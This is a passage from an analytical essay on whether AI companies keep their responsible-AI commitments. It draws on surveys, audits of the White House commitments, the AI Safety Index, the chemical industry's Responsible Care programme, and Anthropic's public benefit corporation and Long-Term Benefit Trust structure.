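*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them were doing their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers couldn't work out how to fit it into their performance reviews. Some of this may be out of date.

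The field has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that awareness had grown, the work had become more routine, and more companies were using guidelines and software tools for it. But staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, though their conclusions are not especially favourable to the industry. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly notes that responsible AI is now an official duty for many people, while a large body of research describes leaders resisting those who argue for it.

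The most recent evidence also points to a lack of authority. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations, all of which had clear commitments and an established system for overseeing AI. When competition increased the pressure to release products, the people responsible for ethics lacked the authority to change major decisions. Four cases can't establish how widespread this is, but they show that a company can create the committees and job titles that practitioners wanted in 2019 without changing who makes the important decisions.

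Ordinary engineers seem to expect to comply when pressed to build something that could restrict people's freedoms. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 programmers and other software staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, about 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. The sample wasn't representative and the question was hypothetical. Since people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are, the true share who would refuse may be lower.

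Refusing may also have become riskier, and an employer has less reason to listen to an engineer who can't easily find another job. An engineer told Widder and colleagues in 2022 that even during the 2008 financial crash, every programmer he knew who lost a job found another within a week or two. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (early 2026), Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, described a widespread fear of not finding another job.

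### What makes a principle usable at work

The research is stronger on obstacles than on remedies. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews, so most proposed remedies rest on what staff believe would help. The proposals are fairly consistent, though, and a hypothetical case shows why.

Suppose a software company has promised to check its products for unfair treatment. On the Thursday before a Monday launch, an engineer finds that a loan-approval model turns down far too many applicants from one district.

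The promise is of little use unless somebody has the power to postpone the launch and the engineer knows who that is. Rakova and colleagues found that responsible AI work often went undone because nobody knew whose job it was. At a workshop on their early findings, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to be able to veto an AI system. They wanted the veto to be final, so that no manager could later override it for commercial reasons.

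It would have been better to find the problem months earlier, before the company trained the model. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project. If the assessment showed that a use was sensitive, a committee had to approve it. Interviewees generally liked this process because a required review doesn't depend on an engineer's courage or a product manager's goodwill. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which can lead to an expert asking harder questions but don't fix anything themselves.

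A review also needs time and money. The engineer in the example may need two weeks to collect better data and retrain the model. If the schedule has no room for that, the company has to choose between its promise and its launch date, and the people choosing will usually have targets that depend on the launch. If the company sets aside the two weeks at the outset, it takes on the expense of keeping its promise before anyone knows whether there is a problem. Ethics staff also wanted their work to count towards the targets companies use to judge teams. One had heard early on that getting the chief executive to adopt a single ethics target would change everything.

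Finally, engineers must be able to report the problem without losing their jobs. Whistleblower law offers some protection, but people's circumstances matter too. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that savings or a supportive family made it easier to object, while dependants or a work visa made it harder. An immigrant who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. A company can reduce the risk by letting people move to other projects, as the company with the policy on military work did. Engineers can also object together. One interviewee thought managers would give way if they might lose a large part of their staff, but only two of the study's participants mentioned unions, and one of them had tried to organise colleagues alone.

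## Do companies act on the principles they publish?

Interviews with engineers can show how a principle stops being followed inside a company, but not how many companies act on their principles. Researchers have tried to find out by questioning companies, checking what they publish and asking experts to grade them. None of these methods shows what the same companies would have done without their principles. The best evidence on that comes from the chemical industry, where some companies joined an ethical programme and similar ones stayed out.

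### What start-ups gave up

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups between January and March 2021. They contacted 3,790 companies around the world and heard back from 225, most in North America and Europe. The average firm was about four years old and had 36 employees. Following ethical principles can be expensive for a company that small. It may have to discard data its product needs, or refuse a police force as a customer when it has few customers.

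Of the 160 firms in the main analysis, 93 (58%) said they had a set of ethical AI principles. The researchers asked those 93 firms whether they had ever taken any of three costly actions because of the principles. About 40% had turned down business, 35% had stopped using some of their training data, and 11% had dismissed an employee who didn't follow the principles. As shares of all 160 firms, counting those without principles as not having acted, the figures are 23%, 21% and 7%.

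The researchers later enlarged the survey. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink 2024) reports 376 responses from 4,593 start-ups, with the share that had principles almost unchanged at 59%. Of the firms with principles in the larger survey, 40% had never given anything up to follow them, according to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The other 60% said they had done so at least once.

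But these are executives' accounts of their own companies, and nobody checked them. A firm that once refused a tiny contract counts the same as one that gave up half its sales. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have turned a customer away for ordinary reasons and remembered it as a matter of principle. More seriously, the researchers asked only firms with principles about the three costly actions. Firms without principles may have refused customers on ethical grounds just as often, in which case writing the principles down made no difference.

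The researchers did ask every firm about some less drastic steps, which allows a comparison between firms with and without principles. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the final version of the first study, reports that start-ups with principles were more likely to train staff about unconscious bias, consult an ethics expert, look for more diverse training data and hire women and ethnic minorities as programmers. But a conscientious founder might well do all of these things and also write a set of principles, so the principles may not have caused the difference.

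The low response rates, 6% in the first survey and 8% in the larger one, could also have inflated the share of firms with principles, because executives who are proud of their company's ethics have more reason to answer questions about them. If firms with principles were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be about 41%, not 58%. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the firms that replied, but they couldn't adjust for how much the other firms cared about ethics.

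### Why some start-ups acted and others didn't

After adjusting for size and location, Bessen and colleagues found that start-ups that worked with other technology firms to obtain data were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have principles. They were also more likely to report costly actions: turning down business (23 points), dropping data (15 points) and dismissing someone (10 points).

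Part of each gap exists because more of these start-ups had principles to act on. If 40% of firms with principles turn down business, a 23-point lead in having principles would by itself produce a gap of about 9 points in turning down business. The remaining 14 points suggest that start-ups with data partners also acted on their principles more often.

One explanation is outside pressure. A technology firm that shares its data may get some of the blame if a start-up misuses it, so it has a reason to demand principles and to care whether the start-up follows them. But Bessen and colleagues make no causal claim, and they can't rule out that start-ups with principles were more likely to find such partners. A start-up that can fall back on a partner's data can also discard some of its own more easily.

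The partners weren't necessarily large, either. Bessen and colleagues write of "high-technology firms" and mention Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples, but they asked only whether the start-up collaborated with "other technology firms" to access data. In the larger survey, Impink found that 48% of start-ups had a data-sharing relationship but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so pressure from those three companies can't account for most of the relationships.

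Experience of privacy law had a narrower effect. Start-ups that had dealt with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. There was no clear difference in whether they had turned down business or dismissed anyone. Complying with the law may have led them to check where their data came from. However, one of the ways a firm could count as experienced in Bessen and colleagues' study was by having deleted data to comply with GDPR. A start-up that deleted customer records because the law required it could have reported the same deletion again as an act of principle.

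Firms that had not adopted ethical principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market and to use neural networks, which often need huge amounts of data. This is consistent with companies adopting principles mainly when they are easy to follow, though firms in different markets also differ in many other ways.

Investors also seem to distinguish between having principles and acting on them. Gilbert + Tobin report that start-ups with an ethics policy raised no more money than those without one. But start-ups that had taken at least three practical steps, such as consulting experts or finding more representative data, did raise more. The researchers reason that investors learn little from a policy because a company can copy the wording from another website. But the money may have come first, since a well-funded start-up can more easily pay for experts and better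 data.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

The audit of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues relied on companies' published records rather than executives' memories. The researchers took their 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. For each indicator, a company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it did what the indicator required. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as the promise to protect children, which didn't say from what or how.

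The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and no company earned all of them.

Companies did best on their promise to label AI-generated audio and images, using methods such as hidden watermarks, so that people could identify them. Their average score was 92%, but half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight help to run an industry coalition that sets the technical standard for such labels, so the promise may have required little beyond what they were already doing.

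The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was either 17% or 23%, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero.

This low score doesn't show that the companies left their models unprotected, because the audit could miss promises that companies kept but didn't report publicly. They had promised the White House that they would secure the weights, but hadn't promised to tell the public how, and describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company may also have shared information with a government or a competitor on terms that prevent it from publishing the details.

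Secrecy is a weaker excuse for some other low scores. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise their models' abilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on that measure to market incentives. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a practice that works only if outsiders know about the reward.

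The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. They also searched for what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first ones signed, so a company could earn points for something it was doing before it promised anything.

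The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, which may have helped their scores. But its members are among the richest companies in the industry, and several of the White House's requests made little sense for smaller firms that mostly use other companies' models.

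### Grading the frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts used evidence available up to June 3 to grade nine companies from A+ to F on areas including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. No company scored higher than a C+.

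Seven of the nine companies graded in the Index had already committed to developing safety frameworks. They were among 16 companies that did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the list of signatories given by Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Had published a safety framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
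| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes (as Google) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes (as Zhipu) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two companies that didn't sign had. The promise may have had an effect, but nine companies are too few to separate it from other influences. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The Index also notes that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The two companies that didn't sign are both Chinese and work under different rules. Mistral and Z.ai signed but still had no published framework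 two years later.

A company can also have a framework without acting on it. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure for using worrying test results to decide whether to release a model, which made its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The Index directly compares some company policies with conduct. Four companies had published or privately described at least part of a system for whistleblowers, and the reviewers thought some of these systems were quite good as written. But they judged that three of the four, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had records that didn't match their policies. Meta, for instance, had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Staff who want to report a problem may learn more from a case like that than from the policy.

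A company can also keep a promise but miss much of its purpose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Testing on that schedule can still protect the public from a released model, but a dangerous system could do damage earlier, while the company's own staff are using it.

The reviewers particularly criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement ready.

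The grades are a poor measure of whether commitments change behaviour, because a company can improve its grade by making a promise. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern whether a company signed an agreement, endorsed a statement or took part in a voluntary scheme, including the institute's own survey. One of the statements called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, so a company trying to build superintelligence would be unlikely to endorse the statement.

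The grades are also hard to compare over time. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all received lower grades than in the winter of 2025, but some of the decline may reflect changes in this edition, which added a new reviewer and indicators on military work and major safety incidents. The reviewers also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

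### What happened in the chemical industry

In October 1989, after the American chemical industry's reputation had fallen sharply, its main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of commitments that every member had to adopt. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones.

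In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. The program had ten guiding principles and more than 100 recommended practices. It specified procedures but let companies choose their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the trade association that ran the program described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

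There were reasons to think this might be enough. Chief executives met regularly and could embarrass a colleague whose company lagged behind. Members could share cheaper ways to cut pollution, and managers might come to see a cleaner plant as part of their job. King and Lenox also saw how the programme could backfire. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders spot the worst polluters. Shared membership makes companies harder to tell apart. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because it lets a company benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

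The results supported the pessimists. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox explained that members of Responsible Care had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, which had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Companies choose whether to join, however, and those with the worst pollution problems may have the most to gain from a better image. If so, members could do badly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't, using records from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which here are influences on a company's decision to join that shouldn't directly affect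 pollution at a particular plant. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and so had joined the association for other reasons. Another was the characteristics of the company's other plants.

By this method, membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled nearly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the chosen influences affecting pollution only through membership. For instance, a company with a bad safety culture might run all its plants badly, which would make its other plants a less reliable guide.

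A simple before-and-after comparison could easily have hidden this result. Suppose a plant outside the programme releases 100 units of pollution and cuts that by 4% a year. After ten years it releases about 66. An identical plant that joins the programme and ends up 15.9% above that level releases about 77. Its owner can truthfully advertise a 23% reduction since joining, even though the plant would have been cleaner outside the programme. Similarly, an AI company that publishes more safety tests each year may still publish fewer than it would have without its commitments, because its competitors and the law are changing too.

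The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. This gives companies more use for advice on preventing accidents and more reason to follow it.

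Economists still disagree about voluntary environmental programmes in general. Some find that they cut pollution substantially, while others find that they do nothing or make matters worse (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The pollution results from Responsible Care are at the unfavourable end of that range, but they come from a programme with unusually weak enforcement.

The industry later tightened the rules. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system, as an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every participant had to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Certification should make it harder to adopt the programme only on paper, but an auditor who confirms that a company has the right procedures hasn't shown that its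 pollution is falling. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without outside certification. Their data end in 2001, so their results can't show whether certification solved the problem.

Most AI companies' commitments still resemble the earlier version of Responsible Care. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some pay the outsiders who test their models. Researchers also lack a public record of how much risk each AI company creates, comparable to the emissions data that exposed the chemical companies. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, so economists could compare members with non-members.

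## Can a public benefit charter and an independent trust bind a company?

Nobody outside a chemical company could make it keep its Responsible Care promises, which probably helps explain the programme's poor record on pollution. An AI company can avoid that weakness by giving outsiders legal power over it. Anthropic has tried to do this by being a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must by law consider the public, and by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of those directors.

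### What directors must do under Delaware law

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance profit against the public's interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors who nearly always favour the shareholders may still be acting legally if they considered the other interests.

Suppose the directors learn that a new model would make some cyberattacks easier. They read the safety team's report, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model anyway because a rival already sells something similar. A shareholder who sued would have to show that the directors were poorly informed, had a personal conflict of interest, or made a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." That would be very hard, and it would be about as hard to win a case against directors who had held the model back for a year and lost the shareholders billions.

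PBC law therefore permits directors to put the public first but gives them very little reason to do so. Anthropic agrees, explaining in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with it. The company created the trust to fill that gap.

Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance. Neither a person harmed by a model nor a charity that speaks for the public can sue over it, because directors owe them no duty under section 365. Under section 367, the shareholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

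The $2 million alternative greatly reduces the stake shareholders need to sue Anthropic. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares at $83 each, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Two per cent of that is $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. In May, when Anthropic was still private and investors valued it at $965 billion, a lawsuit would have needed shareholders with $19.3 billion of stock. A stock market listing usually exposes a company to more pressure for profit, but this one also made it far easier for shareholders to go to court over the company's duty to the public. A pension fund could now sue, and so, probably, could quite a few of Anthropic's own employees.

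Shareholders who sued would still face the same difficulty in winning. Delaware lets a company shield directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages for failing to balance competing interests, so a shareholder who won might get a court order but no money.

By default, a Delaware company can drop its public purpose if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes agree, though its certificate of incorporation can set stricter requirements.

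### Anthropic's report on itself

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. Under section 366, the board sets out its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment. The directors choose both the objectives and the standards. They don't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless the company's own rules require it.

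Anthropic does more than the minimum. It made Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and plans to issue one every year. The company measures itself against five aims, which it lists on the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- Safe practice is universal, with the law behind it.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
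- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in the benefits.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and gives examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, rather than up to a day. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

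Those are good things to have done, but a company with no public purpose could also list the good its customers do with its product. Sacrifices Anthropic made because of the charter would be better evidence that the charter changed its behaviour. The aims aren't conclusive evidence either. Most of them depend on other companies and on governments, as Amodei acknowledges, so they could go unmet even if Anthropic did everything right.

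The trustees write a closing commentary of up to two pages. They are well placed to record disagreements with the company there because, unlike management, they have no financial stake in how the report reads. But a yearly commentary usually comes too late to affect a decision about a particular model.

Anthropic has made one commitment that could become very expensive. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval, for purposes such as large donations or help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The first 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. However, Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it gives up nothing until the fund pays out.

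### Who holds the power

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". The company has five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
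| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote settles most shareholder questions and elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Together, the founders and the trust can therefore choose the entire board. Buyers of Class A shares can't choose any directors, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that they generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

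The founders' power has some limits. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. But a founder can give away 98% of his or her stock and still have a say over the Class F share. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of his or her equity. Founders who do so will have less money at stake in the next release and just as much power to delay it. This counts in favour of the arrangement, although outside shareholders cannot remove a founder whose judgment turns out to be bad.

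The trust has room for five trustees, and one place was empty when Anthropic filed. The trustees choose new members by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, so Daniela Amodei, who sits on it, learns of their choices in advance, though she can't veto them. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption. The trust was designed to be independent of management, but it indirectly made it possible for a manager to join the committee.

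Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust has influence through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the company must warn the trust before certain drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through its directors.

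### Who can overrule the trust

For about three years, outsiders couldn't tell how easily someone could disable the trust. On October 22, 2026, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed its terms.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) publicly outlined three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect investors from the trustees. The necessary majority would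 grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

Shareholders' power to override the trust makes it much weaker and prompted an early criticism. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

The listing addressed part of that criticism. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, and the new Class F share leaves public investors permanently short of a majority in the general vote. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the failsafe that protected investors from the trustees in 2023 now serves the founders and employees, and the trust binds public investors but not founders and employees acting together.

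An agreement also needs somebody to enforce it. Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue over the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the votes in a class called "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year and keep them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together hold roughly a third of the company in Class N shares, which have no votes. If all the other shares were Class A, 10% of them would be worth about $100 billion. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing can meet the one-year condition before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the agreement, without meeting the 10% test. If those three ignored a breach, only a very large investor that had held its shares for at least a year could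 object.

Anthropic's two protections therefore have opposite weaknesses. A shareholder with $2 million in stock can sue over the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but that duty is so loose that the directors will nearly always win. The trust agreement's rules are more definite, but hardly any outsider could afford to enforce them.

### If the chief executive refuses to wait

Sharma suggests that boards work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect the company. For example, Anthropic's safety team might want 90 more days to test a model when the chief executive wants to release it now.

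Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

The safety team could appeal to the board's safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, who both hold seats that the trust fills. They could take the matter to the full board, which can order the chief executive to wait. If all four of the trust's directors voted for the delay, they would win four to three.

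But the trust may not have four directors. One of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the seat were still empty and the rule still applied, a chief executive who opposed the delay could cast the deciding vote on his own decision.

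The trustees couldn't order the delay. They could replace a director who had voted for the release, but this seat had been empty for more than four months, and the disputed delay is only three. The founders couldn't use their special share to remove the trust's directors. They and the employees together might be able to change the trust itself, though presumably not in time. In a dispute this short, the outcome depends on who is already on the board.

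The board wouldn't have to decide under financial pressure. Anthropic's contractual bills average about $17 billion every 90 days, by Zinner's figures, and the company expects to keep $117 billion from its share sale.

If the company released the model on schedule, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue the directors for neglecting the public's interests. The case would almost certainly fail if the minutes showed that the directors had read the safety team's objections and had a reason to reject them. The same rule would apply to an investor who sued because the board had imposed the delay. Safety team members would have no claim as employees under PBC law, though some may own enough shares to sue as investors. The trustees could go to court if someone had broken the trust agreement, but releasing a model against the safety team's advice probably wouldn't break it.

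### Could the mission drift anyway?

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a company can lose its principles even when most of its owners share them. Suppose a responsible company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to run it ruthlessly offers $120. A shareholder with 50 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She dislikes the bidder's plans, but her shares almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she would give up the gain without stopping the takeover. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Many of them might have refused the offer if they had thought the outcome depended on them.

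A Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applied this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, and doubted that their unusual structures could withstand the pull of profit. Anthropic has a good defense against drift through a takeover. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote, with no say over the trust's directors. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will take longer. Staggered terms wouldn't be enough by themselves, though, because Twitter's directors had them and still sold the company to Elon Musk.

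Pressure can also come from inside a company. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last, and most of those who had removed him then left.

Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, and on Mowshowitz's reading they have a formal role in overruling the trust. It is uncertain how they would use this power. Many joined because they worry about AI and might side with the trustees, but they also own shares, and a long delay could cost them a good deal of money. Google and other suppliers have no general vote through their Class N shares, but they have rights under their financing contracts. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't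 show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, cited the OpenAI affair as reason to doubt that inventive corporate structures can do much to contain the profit motive. After Anthropic's filing, Frazier interviewed him in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026) about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

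There is very little history to judge by. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard Law School, counted only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's came into open conflict with its owner, Unilever, which it accused of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism. OpenAI had its crisis in 2023, and Anthropic is the third company. The first two cases are discouraging, but the arrangements differed. Unlike Anthropic, neither Ben & Jerry's nor OpenAI had founders who held a permanent majority of the general vote and said they shared the guardians' aims.

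The strongest argument for Anthropic's design may be that no investor can stop a delay that the founders and the trustees both want. This also makes the design hard to test from outside, because the trust has an independent effect only when it disagrees with the founders.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, notes that Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that Narasimhan's arrival had given trust-appointed directors a majority of the board. Kreps resigned the following month, ending that majority. The trust is not known to have stopped or delayed a release, changed a company policy, or replaced a director over a disagreement.

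The trust may still influence the company without open conflict. Trustees give advice in private, and managers may drop a plan because they expect the trust's directors to oppose it. The choice of directors could also matter a lot if the trust picks people the founders wouldn't have.

The appointments give little sign that the trust has made the board more careful than one chosen entirely by the founders. Besides Narasimhan and Liddell, the trust's directors include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and many large companies would be glad to have any of the three. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the trustees made their name in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks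 the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Such people might still insist on a delay if they had to, and Bernanke has experience with unpopular decisions from his time at the Federal Reserve.

The empty board seat may be more revealing, because it left the trust without its majority for more than four months in 2026, while Anthropic prepared to list its shares and amended its certificate of incorporation. Trustees who expected to have to outvote management would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly, though finding a director for a company of that size can easily take that long.

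## Can a nonprofit parent and state attorneys general bind a company?

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly defied its founders, so nobody knows who would win a dispute between them. OpenAI had such a dispute in November 2023, when the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. When the company later tried to free its business from the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, resisted more effectively than the directors had.

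### A charity with a business inside it

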